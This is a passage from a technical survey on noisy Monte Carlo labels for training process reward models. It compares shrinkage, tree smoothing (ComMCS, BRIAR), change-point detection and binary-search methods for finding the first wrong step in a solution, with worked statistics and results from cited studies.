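Rollouts from the next step are as informative about the current step as the current step's own rollouts if the next step doesn't change the chance of success. If the next step settles the outcome, its rollouts all give the same result, so together they count as only one rollout from the current step.

#### How ComMCS chooses the weight

The value of σ² for a particular step is unknown, so Sun and colleagues estimate it from the reward model they are training. The model has nine outputs, one for each possible label from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/8, which together give a predicted distribution of the next step's value. The method then tries weights from a fixed list and changes the label only if one of them lowers the estimated variance. The extra calculation adds less than 1% to the training time and needs no new rollouts.

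ComMCS substitutes K/n for p when it estimates the variance of the current step's label. With 0 or 8 successes in 8 rollouts, this estimate is zero, so no mixture can have a lower estimated variance and the label never changes. A step with a value of 0.9 gets 8 successes 43% of the time, so ComMCS leaves many such labels unchanged.

Choosing the weight c based on the label also introduces a little bias, because the proof of unbiasedness assumes that c is fixed. If c is 1 after 8 successes and 0.8 after any other count, the average label for a step with p = 0.9 is about 0.909. The average is too high because labels from 8 successes stay unchanged, while most of the lower labels are pulled up.

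Sun and colleagues assume that the next step's value follows a bell curve. To check this, they sampled 128 next steps from a prefix and ran 128 rollouts from each. They plotted the results for solutions to five randomly chosen problems, and the plots looked bell-shaped. But success rates from 128 rollouts have a standard error of up to 0.044, so they would form a narrow bell even if every next step had the same value. A bell curve also describes the fraction problem poorly, because the second step's value there is either 0.95 or 0.20.

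#### Whether it improves the reward model

The experiments meet the main condition of the averaging rule because the same model, Llemma-7B, generated both the solutions and the rollouts. It wrote 15 solutions to each training problem, 180,000 in all, and ran 8 rollouts from every step. Sun and colleagues then trained reward models from two base models and used them to choose among N solutions to each test problem. The results are averages over three random seeds.

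| Base model and test | N | Without ComMCS | With ComMCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, MATH-500 | 32 | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek, MATH-500 | 128 | 25.0% | 26.6% |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 32 | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 128 | 31.6% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 128 | 85.4% | 86.6% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 128 | 90.3% | 91.1% |

When the reward models guided a beam search instead, ComMCS raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.4 points for Qwen and 0.8 for DeepSeek. With 128 candidates, a DeepSeek model trained the usual way, on soft labels with cross-entropy loss, scored 25.8% on MATH-500, 0.8 points below the full method.

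An experiment with fixed weights casts some doubt on whether variance reduction explains the gain. Giving the next step a weight of 0.01 lowers the variance by only about 2% in the worked case, but it raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy with 32 candidates from 23.6% to 25.2%, nearly three quarters of the full method's gain. A weight of 0.1, which lowers the variance by about 15%, gave 25.8%, the same as the full method. Such a small change in the labels is unlikely to raise accuracy this much, so part of the difference is probably variation between training runs.

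The results also changed with the assumed width of the bell curve. With 128 candidates, the gain fell from 1.6 points to 0.6 and 0.5 under two narrower curves. With 16 candidates, ComMCS lost 1.2 points under one of these narrower curves. Small gains would not be surprising, because training already averages out much of the noise that ComMCS removes.

### Smoothing a whole tree

ComMCS uses one neighbour of each step, whereas BRIAR passes information in both directions through a tree, so that every estimate draws on every other. Yang and colleagues designed BRIAR for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many solutions to a problem and learns which steps to repeat. BRIAR cuts the solutions into segments of 160 to 480 tokens and arranges them in a tree up to five segments deep. It grows the tree where the outcome is least certain. By default, each expanded node gets six children,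 each with at least six rollouts.

#### The random-walk model

BRIAR treats values in the tree as a *random walk*. Each child's value equals its parent's value plus a random change that averages zero, as the averaging rule requires. The variance of the change is

2.2 × (p̃(1 − p̃) + 0.01) × (1 + 0.4d)

Here d is the segment's length relative to the average. The estimate p̃ is (K + ½)/(n + 1), where n is the number of rollouts that pass through the parent and K is the number of those that succeed. The middle factor follows the bound on the variance, so the model predicts large changes when the parent's rollouts are evenly split between success and failure, and small changes when nearly all of them agree. At the end of each rollout, BRIAR treats the result, 1 or 0, as a measurement of the final value with a noise variance of 0.05.

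#### The upward and downward passes

The calculation uses a standard method from engineering, the *Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother*, which people developed for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. It has two passes:

1. The upward pass starts from the final answers. Each node combines its children's estimates into an estimate of its own value. A child's estimate with variance v becomes an estimate of the parent with variance v + σ², where σ² is the variance of the change between them. The parent averages these estimates, with weights inversely proportional to their variances.
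2. The downward pass starts from the bare problem, whose estimate now reflects every rollout in the tree. Each child then gets the value (1 − G) × (the parent's final estimate) + G × (the child's estimate from the upward pass).

The weight G is σ²/(σ² + v), the same formula as in the small-area models. It is close to 1 if the child has many rollouts below it and its parent is undecided, and it falls toward 0 if the child's own evidence is weak or the parent is nearly settled. The parent's final estimate already includes the child's rollouts, but using it here does not count them twice. The shrinkage formula gives the child's best estimate for any known parent value, and averaging over the parent's possible values given the data replaces the known value with the parent's best estimate.

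Suppose a problem has two first steps with six rollouts each. Step A has 5 successes and step B has 2. Ignoring segment length, and treating each rollout as a single further change, BRIAR's default settings give these results:

| | Bare problem | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 7 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Raw success rate | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Weight G | – | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Smoothed value | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.37 |

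The credit for a step is its smoothed value minus its parent's, which is 0.22 for A and −0.22 for B.

Yang and colleagues prove that the two passes give the linear estimate with the lowest mean squared error if the model's variances are right. The running time is proportional to the size of the tree. In their test, the two passes took 0.11 milliseconds per tree, while solving all the equations at once took 4.82 milliseconds.

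#### The audit and the ablations

To check the estimates, Yang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to build 128 trees for problems from MATH-500 and the AIME 2024 high-school competition. They ran 256 separate rollouts from each node and treated the success rates as the true values. Among steps that changed the true value by at least 0.05, they counted a step as having the wrong sign if the method gave it positive credit when its true effect was negative, or the reverse.

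Among the comparison methods, *child means* estimates a parent's value as the plain average of its children's values, and *uniform smoothing* is the random walk with the same variance everywhere. The last column gives the average score on five benchmarks for a model trained with each kind of estimate.

| Estimate | MSE of values | Rank correlation of credit with truth | Steps with the wrong sign | Benchmark average |
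|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child means | 0.0241 | 0.61 | 24.8% | 46.3 |
| Uniform smoothing | 0.0189 | 0.74 | 15.2% | 47.1 |
| BRIAR | 0.0138 | 0.85 | 8.9% | 48.1 |

BRIAR's MSE was 43% lower than that of child means and 27% lower than that of uniform smoothing. The full method's benchmark average was 1.8 points higher than that of child means. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the full method's average has a standard error of 0.2 points over three seeds. Other parts of the method mattered about as much. Choosing branches by the model's uncertainty about its next word, instead of by the uncertainty of the outcome, lowered the average by 1.5 points. Reducing the minimum number of rollouts per child from six to four lowered the average by 0.8 points, and reducing the minimum to two lowered the average by 2.0.

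### Where BRIAR's gains come from

Shrinkage toward the parent cannot explain the fall in wrong signs. The credit for a step equals

G × (the child's upward estimate − the parent's final estimate)

and G is always positive, so it changes the size of the credit but never its sign. The improvement must come from better estimates of the two values inside the brackets. The child's estimate combines everything below it with sensible weights, and the parent's also draws on its other children and on the rest of the tree.

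The weighting matters most when children have different numbers of rollouts. Suppose one child succeeded in its only rollout and another in 3 of 9. Averaging their success rates gives the parent a value of 0.67, although 6 of the 10 rollouts failed. Pooling the rollouts gives 0.40, but nine of them come from one child, whose success rate may be unusual for that parent. BRIAR's weights fall between these two methods, nearly equal when the children's values vary a lot and nearly proportional to their rollout counts when the values vary little.

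The audit didn't compare against the pooled success rate, the usual estimate in other tree methods and the closest counterpart to K/n, so it doesn't measure how much smoothing would improve on a raw label. The reference values are also slightly noisy. The difference between two success rates, each estimated from 256 rollouts, has a standard error of up to 0.044, so some of the apparent sign errors among steps with small effects are mistakes in the reference. This affects every row of the table and probably makes BRIAR's true error rate a little lower than 8.9%.

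BRIAR's default variances also conflict with its own theory. At p̃ = 0.5, the variance of a change is 2.2 × 0.26, or 0.57 before the adjustment for length, but the limit in the proof is 0.25. A larger variance for the change raises G and so reduces shrinkage. However, BRIAR also inflates the variances below the child, which makes the child's evidence look weaker, and G depends mainly on the ratio between the variance of the change and the variances below the child.

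How much BRIAR under-shrinks therefore depends on how the tree stores the rollouts. If each of six rollouts counts as a single change, as in Yang and colleagues' worked example, G is about 0.85 for an undecided step. Sharing the total squared change equally over five steps would give κ = 4 and a weight of 6/10 = 0.6 at the first step, so the label would move 40% of the way to its parent instead of 15%. If the tree stores each rollout as four separate segments below that step, the extra variances lower G to about 0.64, close to the theoretical weight of 0.6. Yang and colleagues describe G as an empirical Bayes factor, but the constants are fixed in either case. A developer could instead estimate them from the spread of the labels.

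#### From reinforcement learning to PRM labels

Smoothing suits the reinforcement learning credit that the audit measured better than it suits PRM labels. In reinforcement learning, the model in training writes every step itself, so the averaging rule holds unless the branching distorts it. BRIAR also rescales the credits in each tree to a standard spread before training, so shrinking them all by the same proportion has no effect. Soft labels are not rescaled this way, so their bias passes into the PRM's scores.

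The typical PRM dataset also has a different shape. Each solution is a single path, with fresh rollouts from every step and no siblings. The same two passes still work on a path, where they combine the labels of earlier and later steps with the solution's own final answer. For the fifth step of a nine-step solution, with 8 rollouts per step and equal shares of squared change, the best linear weights remove these shares of the sampling MSE:

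| Information added to the step's own rollouts | MSE removed |
|---|---|
| Parent's label | 24% |
| Labels of all earlier steps | 26% |
| Labels of all earlier and later steps, and the final answer | 42% |

The parent's label contains nearly all the useful information from earlier steps, so going further back adds very little. Later steps add much more, making the label about as accurate as one from 14 rollouts. These figures hold only if the completer wrote the solution and the developer did not select it by its answer.

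They are also averages, and a random walk with small, regular changes is a poor model of a solution that goes wrong at one step. Smoothing spreads the drop at that step over the neighbouring steps. It raises the label of the mistake and lowers the label of the correct step before it, which makes the mistake harder for a developer to find.

### Other ways of using the tree

Most tree methods in reinforcement learning don't shrink their estimates. *TreeRL* (2025) sets a node's value to the share of answers below it that are correct, and rewards a step for improving on both its parent's value and the average for the problem. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) also averages the outcomes below each prefix. *Multi-Branch Policy Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses child means without adjustment.

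*LEAF* (Gerogiannis, Yegorova and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree without extra rollouts. It takes eight complete responses to a question about recorded speech and groups those that begin with the same words. A group's average reward estimates the value of its shared beginning, with a variance that falls as 1/n, where n is the group's size. Prefixes that appear in only one response are discarded, but a group may still have just two members. If rewards were 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the true success rate were 0.5, the average of two would have a standard error of 0.35. The parent's group includes the child's responses, so moving the child's estimate toward the parent's in effect moves it toward its siblings' estimates.

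The closest relative of parent shrinkage is the method of Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCAD*, which trains AI agents that divide long tasks into subtasks. It compares attempts that reached the same point and then chose different subtasks. For a point that N attempts reached, with an average success rate of Q, the baseline is

(N × Q + ν × μ)/(N + ν)

where μ is the success rate on the whole task and ν is a number of imaginary attempts. With N = 4, Q = 0.25, μ = 0.6 and ν = 2, for example, the baseline is 0.37. Wu and colleagues leave the success rates of the individual choices unshrunk. Before rescaling, the shrinkage therefore shifts the credit for every choice at that point by the same amount and leaves the differences between choices unchanged. This steadies the comparison with the parent but doesn't make the estimate for any single choice less noisy.

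*GraphPO* (2026) gets more data for each estimate by merging prefixes from different branches that have reached equivalent points and pooling their rollouts. For example, two solutions to the fraction problem might both arrive at 5x = 6x − 14 in different words. If each has 8 rollouts, merging them gives 16 and halves the sampling variance. Unlike shrinkage toward the parent, this adds no bias if the two prefixes really have the same value. But 5x = 6x − 7 also looks much like 5x = 6x − 14, and merging those two would combine values of 0.20 and 0.95.

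Statisticians have applied the same idea to *decision trees*, which predict by sorting data into ever smaller groups. In *Hierarchical Shrinkage*, Agarwal, Tan and colleagues (2022) move each group's prediction toward the averages of the larger groups that contain it. The distance depends on one setting and the number of data points in each larger group. They prove that this is equivalent to ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large coefficients, and report better predictions on a wide range of datasets. *Dynamic Hierarchical Empirical Bayes* (2018) uses a parent group's estimate as the prior for its children in a tree of online advertising data. The children in these trees are subgroups of their parent's data, so the averaging rule always holds, with no outside model that could make it fail.

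A developer can also smooth the reward model's scores rather than the labels. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) adds a penalty on squared differences between the scores of neighbouring tokens. If training adjusts both scores in each pair, minimising the penalty alone sets every score halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. The pull toward the parent's score introduces bias. To avoid this, the method treats the later score as fixed when it calculates each update, so the penalty moves each score only toward the next one. In theory, the scores then form a martingale and stay consistent with the averaging rule.

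*TDRM* (2025) trains a PRM by *temporal difference learning*, which adjusts each step's score toward the scores of the steps after it. Its scores changed more smoothly between steps than an ordinary PRM's. Smoothness alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that gave every step the same score would have perfectly smooth scores.

*ReST-RL* (2025) uses short rollouts instead of complete ones to estimate a prefix's value. The language model writes only the next step, and a value model scores the result. If the value model is unbiased and no noisier than the model that would have judged the finished answer, each short rollout has no more variance than a complete one, because σ² cannot exceed q(1 − q). After the correct first step of the fraction problem, the variance before any scoring error is 0.09 for a short rollout and 0.16 for a complete one. This advantage depends on an accurate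 value model, and a developer still collecting labels to train one cannot assume that it is unbiased.

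## Finding the first wrong step from noisy counts

Smoothing makes labels more accurate on average, but it also makes it harder to locate where a solution first goes wrong, which many developers need to know. Luo and colleagues, for example, label each solution only up to its first wrong step, which they consider enough to train a PRM. With 8 rollouts per step, it is hard to tell whether a low count is due to a mistake or to chance.

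### How shrinkage can hide a mistake

Suppose a step has no successes in 8 rollouts and its parent has a value of 0.80. The step's shrunk label is 0.80κ/(8 + κ), which is 0.27 for κ = 4 and 0.57 for κ = 20. If the step had really kept its parent's value, all 8 rollouts would fail in only about 1 in 390,000 batches, so the count is very strong evidence of a drop. With κ = 20, however, the label would still pass a cut-off of 0.5.

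Shrinkage toward any positive target raises every label above zero, so the usual rule for hard labels, "correct if above zero", marks every step as correct. A developer who wants to keep this rule has to apply it to the success counts before shrinking.

The formula moves each label toward the parent value by the same fraction of the gap between them, whether the gap is large or small. This suits step values that scatter smoothly around the parent's value. But the value often stays nearly level and then drops abruptly at a mistake, in which case a large gap is more likely to be real than a small one.

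### A prior with two kinds of step

A prior with two kinds of step describes such solutions better. In this illustration, 90% of steps keep the parent value q, and the other 10% contain a mistake that cuts the completer's chance of success to 0.02. A ten-step solution with one mistake would have this error rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a step with K successes in n rollouts contains the mistake is

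A/(A + B), with A = 0.1 × 0.02^K × 0.98^(n − K) and B = 0.9 × q^K × (1 − q)^(n − K)

After 0 successes in 8 with a parent value of 0.15, for example, A is 0.085 and B is 0.245, so the chance of a mistake is 0.085/0.330, or 26%. Other counts give these results:

| Parent value | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 49% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
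| 0.50 | 96% | 33% | 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.30 | 62% | 7% | 0.4% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.15 | 26% | 4% | 0.5% | 52% | 91% |

If the parent value is 0.80, zero successes in 8 rollouts make a mistake nearly certain. If the parent value is 0.15, the same count is weak evidence, because a sound step fails all 8 rollouts 27% of the time. It then takes 32 failures in a row to raise the chance of a mistake to 91%. Hard labels ignore this difference. They also mark a step with 1 success in 8 as correct when the parent value is 0.80, although the chance of a mistake is then 99.5%.

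The best estimate of the step value is the average of 0.02 and q, weighted by these chances. After 0 successes in 8 rollouts, this estimate is 0.02 for a parent value of 0.80 and 0.12 for a parent value of 0.15. Linear shrinkage with κ = 4 gives 0.27 and 0.05, respectively. The two-kind prior raises the label more for the low parent value, where zero successes are weak evidence of a wrong step, while linear shrinkage raises it more for the high parent value, where they are strong evidence.

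If this prior described the steps exactly and every parent had a value of 0.80, raw labels from 8 rollouts would have an MSE of 0.018. Linear shrinkage with the best target and κ would reduce it to 0.014, and the two-kind estimate would reduce it to 0.0004. Real gains would be much smaller, because the calculation assumes that the developer knows the parent value exactly and that no values other than 0.80 and 0.02 occur.

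The results also depend on the value assumed after a mistake. The faulty step 5x = 6x − 7 had 2 successes in 8 and a parent value of 0.80, and its chance of being a mistake in the table is 49%. Assuming a value of 0.20 after a mistake, to allow for completers that recover from errors, would raise that chance to 97%. A beta distribution over the possible values after a mistake would cover both cases.

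The assumption that sound steps keep their parent's value conflicts with the averaging rule when the completer wrote the solution and nobody selected it based on its answer. Sound steps must then gain enough value to offset the losses from mistakes, so if the parent's value is 0.80, they would average 0.89. The assumption is more reasonable for solutions selected because their final answers were wrong, since the values in those solutions fall on average.

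### Using all the counts in a solution

Later steps can expose a false zero. If the completer often succeeds from step 4, then step 3 probably did not ruin the solution, whatever its own count. A *change-point model* uses this evidence. In its simplest form, every step before the mistake has the value q, and every step from the mistake onward has the value 0.02. For each step t that might be the first wrong one, the developer multiplies the probabilities of all the counts:

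score(t) = [product of q^K × (1 − q)^(n − K) over steps before t] × [product of 0.02^K × 0.98^(n − K) over steps from t on]

If every step is equally likely beforehand to be the first wrong one, dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives the chance for that step. As an illustration, take a six-step solution with a wrong final answer, q = 0.30 and 8 rollouts per step:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
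|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of being the first wrong step | 0% | 1% | 31% | 2% | 62% | 4% |

A rule that picks the first step with zero successes would choose step 3. Under the model, step 5 is the most likely first mistake, because two successes at step 4 have only a 1% chance after a mistake at step 3. Step 3 still has a 31% chance of being the first mistake, because eight rollouts from a sound step would rarely all fail either. If the developer ran 8 more rollouts from step 3 and got 2 successes, the chance for step 5 would rise to 89%.

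Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, use a simpler rule that also depends on later steps. They place the failure at the first step after which no tested prefix has a success rate above 0.1. With 8 rollouts per prefix, this means no successes from that step on, so the rule would also pick step 5 in the example. They chose this rule because zero counts are common with so few rollouts, and later prefixes can still have successes.

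One lucky success late in a solution is enough to move the failure point past the real mistake. If the value is 0.02 and five steps are left to test, there is a 55% chance that at least one of the 40 rollouts succeeds. Subhnil and colleagues reduce this problem by running 16 rollouts from some prefixes, so that a single success there stays below the cut-off. Their labels agreed with a reference based on more rollouts in 63.8% of cases when they used 8 rollouts and in 75.4% when they used 16.

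#### A published change-point method

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, fit a fuller change-point model, which allows several rises and falls of unknown size. They ran 50 rollouts from every step of solutions by small Qwen3 models and found the changes in three stages:

1. PELT, a standard change-point algorithm, divides the solution into segments with constant values. It maximises the binomial likelihood of the counts, minus a penalty for each boundary. Du and colleagues set the penalty so that at most 2% of simulated solutions with a constant value got a false boundary.
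2. They pool the rollouts on each side of a boundary and keep it only if there is at least a 95% chance that the value changes by more than 0.1.
3. They discard a boundary if moving it to a neighbouring step would fit the counts almost as well.

For the chance of a right answer, 3,600 of 10,369 boundaries survived. In simulations with a single change of 0.2, the method found the exact step 73% to 77% of the time, and it falsely marked a step in fewer than 4 of every 10,000 solutions with constant values. Testing each pair of neighbouring steps separately found the exact step only 38% to 42% of the time and falsely marked a step in 14% to 25% of the solutions with constant values.

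Du and colleagues also chose steps using half of the real rollouts and checked them using the other half. Between 97% and 99% of the steps chosen by the change-point method passed the check, compared with 10% to 36% of those chosen by separate tests. The separate tests are prone to the winner's curse because they pick out the most extreme differences among hundreds.

The method gets its statistical power from pooling rollouts across the steps in a segment. A segment of 25 steps with 50 rollouts per step contains 1,250 rollouts, while a whole nine-step solution with 8 rollouts per step has 72. With a typical PRM dataset, a change-point model could therefore find a drop in success rate from 0.80 to 0.02 but would miss most changes of 0.1 or 0.2.

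The method also assumes that values change in jumps. When Du and colleagues simulated a gradual change spread over five steps, the method still attributed the change to a single step in 81% of solutions. They estimate that the chance of a right answer changes gradually like this in 2% to 6% of their real solutions.

### Binary search and its errors

Labelling every step is expensive, so Luo and colleagues look for the first mistake by binary search:

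1. They take a solution with a wrong answer and run 8 rollouts from its midpoint.
2. If any rollout succeeds, they treat the first half as correct and search the second half. If none does, they search the first half.
3. They repeat this until the remaining piece is short enough to count as one step.

For a solution with 16 pieces, the search needs four tests, or 32 rollouts, while labelling every piece needs 128. If no test gives a false result, as Luo and colleagues assume when they describe the search, it always finds the first wrong piece.

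Suppose the mistake is in piece 15 and every sound prefix has a value of 0.10. The search should test the prefixes that end in pieces 8, 12, 14 and 15, and the first three are sound. Each sound prefix has a 43% chance of a false zero, so the chance of at least one false zero is 1 − (1 − 0.9⁸)³, or 82%. A false zero on the first test confines the search to the first eight pieces, so it places the mistake at least seven pieces too early.

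The chance of at least one false zero in three tests falls quickly on easier problems and with more rollouts:

| Value of the sound prefixes | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 46% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Checking steps in order and stopping at the first zero would be even less reliable than binary search. It would test up to 14 sound prefixes, and with a value of 0.10 it would stop too early more than 99.9% of the time. Binary search makes fewer tests, so it has fewer chances to fail. Labelling every step can do better than both, but only if the developer disregards an early zero when later steps have successes.

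To reduce false results, Luo and colleagues left out problems that were too hard or too easy for the completer. Even then, a search loses information because it treats 1 success and 8 successes alike. On a small test set, their PRM classified 70.1% of steps correctly when trained on soft labels from the search and 63.3% when trained on hard labels.

Subhnil and colleagues replayed a similar search on stored rollouts. The search checked every second step, then narrowed the interval that contained the failure. It came within two steps of the reference in 80.4% of cases and used about 6.6 prefixes per solution. A search with new rollouts would probably do worse, because the replayed search used the same counts that defined the reference.

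#### Searching with unreliable tests

Computer scientists have studied this problem as noisy binary search. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) considers a row of coins sorted by their unknown chances of landing heads, where the task is to find the place at which the chance crosses a threshold. Prefixes fit this description if their values never rise along the solution. The obvious remedy is to repeat each test until the whole search is unlikely to fail. For M coins and a failure rate of δ, the number of tosses grows in proportion to

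(1/ε²) × log M × log(log M/δ)

where ε is the margin around the threshold within which a mistake doesn't matter. Better algorithms avoid the extra factor of log log M. For a 16-step solution that factor is small, and the cost depends mainly on how far apart the values of sound and wrong prefixes are.

Under Luo and colleagues' rule, more rollouts also let more wrong prefixes pass, so the developer has to raise the cut-off too. If the developer runs 100 rollouts and requires at least 5 successes, a sound prefix with a value of 0.10 fails 2% of the time and a wrong one with a value of 0.02 passes 5% of the time.

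Another option is to use each test to update the probability that the mistake is in each half of the solution, instead of ruling out one half. Suppose both halves are equally likely to contain the mistake, and 0 of 8 rollouts from the midpoint succeed. If sound prefixes have a value of 0.80, the mistake is almost certainly in the first half. If they have a value of 0.10, the probability that it is in the first half rises only from 50% to 66%. A developer who tracks these probabilities can return to the second half if later tests make it more likely.

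### Spending rollouts where the doubt is greatest

Under the two-kind prior, a step whose rollouts all fail is at least 95% likely to be a mistake after 4 rollouts if the parent value is 0.80, 8 if it is 0.50, 16 if it is 0.30 and 37 if it is 0.15. A fixed budget of 8 rollouts per step is therefore more than enough for easy problems and far too small for hard ones.

EpicPRM follows a similar pattern. To build this labelling method, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, changed binary search in three ways:

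- They start with 16 rollouts and add more until about 10 succeed, up to a maximum of 72. Hard problems therefore get more rollouts.
- They mark a step as wrong if its success measure is at most half of the problem-level value.
- They begin the search earlier in the solution for hard problems and later for easy ones.

The relative cut-off helps with mistakes that the completer can repair. In the fraction problem, with a problem-level value of 0.73, it would mark 5x = 6x − 7 as wrong after 5 or fewer successes in 16 rollouts, which happens 92% of the time. A hard label would nearly always accept the step. On hard problems, the cut-off rejects few sound steps because of the extra rollouts. A sound step with a value of 0.15 and 67 rollouts would fall below it about 5% of the time.

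Sun, Du and colleagues also replace K/n with a ratio that weights each rollout by its log perplexity, a measure of how improbable the rollout's words were under the completer. The ratio still depends on a random sample of rollouts, although they argue that the weighting removes the effect of chance. K/n is already unbiased, whereas the weighting makes the success rate look too low if right answers come from more confident rollouts, as seems likely. With no successes, both the ratio and K/n are 0.

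The starting point is based on 22,000 wrong solutions in which the first mistake came earlier on harder problems. If rollouts were used to locate those mistakes, false zeros may explain part of this pattern, because they are most common on hard problems and make the first mistake appear earlier than it was.

Han, Buntine and Shareghi use the model's uncertainty to decide which steps to test first. They calculate each step's uncertainty from its token probabilities, then test the steps in order of how sharply uncertainty rose from the step before. They stop at the first tested step whose success measure is below the problem-level value. They label that step and all later ones "wrong", and all earlier ones "correct".

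Each study compared the cost of different searches on the same solutions:

| Study and search | Steps tested | Rollouts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Du and colleagues: step by step | 4,204 | 210,000 | 76.7 million |
| Sun, Du and colleagues: binary | 2,620 | 134,000 | 42.5 million |
| Sun, Du and colleagues: EpicPRM | 2,539 | 70,000 | 27.3 million |
| Han, Buntine and Shareghi: EpicPRM | 3,144 | 105,000 | 36.4 million |
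| Han, Buntine and Shareghi: uncertainty order | 1,498 | 69,000 | 21.8 million |

EpicPRM used 64% fewer tokens than the step-by-step search on 800 wrong solutions. Its adjusted starting point reduced the number of tests by only 3% compared with ordinary binary search. Most of the additional saving came from using about 28 rollouts per test instead of about 51. The comparison also favors EpicPRM because the other two searches ran 48 rollouts for every test. A step-by-step search with the usual 8 rollouts per test would have needed only about 34,000 in total, though it would have produced many more false zeros.

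The uncertainty order used 40% fewer tokens than EpicPRM on 1,500 solutions, of which 1,040 had wrong answers. It took an average of 1.33 to 1.51 tests to find a step to blame, depending on the model that wrote the solution. Han, Buntine and Shareghi conclude that uncertainty is a good guide to errors.

But a random order might do almost as well. Every step after a mistake tends to have a low success rate, so the search can stop at any of them. In a ten-step solution with a mistake at step 5, six of the nine steps on the list are at or after the mistake, so a random order would need 1.43 tests on average. Sound steps can stop the search too, since a step whose true value equals the problem-level value will have an estimate below it about half the time by chance. The study did not test steps in random order, so its low number of tests is weak evidence that ordering by uncertainty helps.

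#### How good the resulting labels are

Most of the evidence on label quality comes from PRMs trained on the labels. Sun, Du and colleagues trained the same base model on three datasets and tested it on ProcessBench. The model scored 35.5 with 50,000 steps labelled by EpicPRM, 26.6 with the much larger Math-Shepherd data and 41.1 with the human labels of PRM800K. The datasets also contained different solutions, so the labelling method may not explain the whole gain over Math-Shepherd.

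Han, Buntine and Shareghi made a cleaner comparison by labelling the same 40,000 solutions in different ways. The PRM scored 40.7 with labels from EpicPRM and 40.3 with labels from the uncertainty order, a search that uses less compute and is not designed to find the first mistake. The score fell to 23.5 when they placed the mistake at a random step without running any rollouts, so the location of the mistake clearly matters.

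#### When there is no single step to find

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, spent far more rollouts on each failure. They studied AI agents that fix software bugs. They restarted each failed run from many of its intermediate points and counted how often the agent then succeeded. Their schedule adds rollouts in four stages:

1. They run 8 rollouts from every fifth step, or every tenth later in the run.
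2. Where the success rate falls by at least 0.25 between two tested points, they test the midpoint and repeat until the drop lies between two consecutive steps.
3. They increase the number of rollouts on both sides of the largest drop to 32.
4. They look for the *point of no return*, the step from which the agent's chance of success stays below 0.15, using the upper limit of a one-sided 95% Wilson interval. With 24 rollouts, this requires no successes at all, because a single one would raise the limit to 0.17.

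This schedule takes 276 rollouts per failed run. In simulations based on the measured curves, it found the exact step with the largest drop in only 28% of cases and came within three steps of it in 47%. Skipping the third stage reduced the number of rollouts to 147 and the share of exact hits to 16%.

The winner's curse also appeared in the real data. In 34 of 47 failed runs, the drop that had looked largest shrank after the extra rollouts, and a smaller drop that had not been rechecked became the largest. A developer who adds rollouts only to the leading candidate can end up with a new leading candidate based on just 8 rollouts. Continuing until the leading candidate has enough rollouts would avoid this but use more compute.

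Shen and colleagues also tried to save rollouts by first testing the step that a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, flagged as the first mistake. The simulated search confirmed a large drop in the agent's chance of success at that step in only 40 of 940 attempts, and the average number of rollouts fell only from 276 to 255. At 67% of the steps flagged by four such judges, the agent's measured chance of success did not drop. A judge flags a visible mistake in the text, but the agent may recover from that mistake or may already have been likely to fail.

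Many of the failures also had no abrupt drop. In 30 of the 47 runs, the largest drop made up less than half of the total loss, even after Shen and colleagues smoothed the curves so that they could only fall. The agent took about 60 steps per run across all tasks, including successes, and over that many steps it can go wrong more gradually than a model solving a short mathematics problem. When the decline is gradual, the point of no return is a more reliable label than the first wrong step, and the schedule found a point of no return in all 47 runs.

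## Shrinking labels before training or training on counts

A developer can put the prior in the labels or in the loss function. If the labels are shrunk before training, the trained reward model inherits the shrinkage target. The developer can instead store K and n for every prefix and have the model learn a target and a prior strength κ during training. Li and colleagues do this in BetaPRM, the reward model they present in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*.

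### What a model learns from shrunk labels

As with the problem-level value, a PRM trained on shrunk labels learns w × p + (1 − w) × m no matter how much data it has, where m is the value the labels are shrunk toward. Whether shrinkage is still worthwhile depends on how many labels the network averages.

Suppose G prefixes share the same step value, target and score. Let a be the average of p(1 − p), and σ² the average squared distance between step values and their targets, so κ = a/σ².

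1. With raw labels, the score averages nG rollouts, so its MSE is a/(nG).
2. With shrunk labels, the sampling part falls to w²a/(nG), but the bias adds (1 − w)²σ².
3. Shrinkage therefore helps only if (1 − w)²σ² is less than (1 − w²)a/(nG).
4. With the usual weight, w = n/(n + κ), this condition simplifies to G < 2 + κ/n.

| κ | Limit on G, n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
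| 4 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 18 | 4 | 3 |

With 8 rollouts per label and a κ of 4, shrinking the labels makes the scores worse as soon as the network pools three labels, and a PRM trained on millions of steps probably pools far more than that. The scores get worse because the target is counted too many times. It should count as κ imaginary rollouts for the whole group, but shrinking each label separately adds κ per label, or Gκ for a group of G labels.

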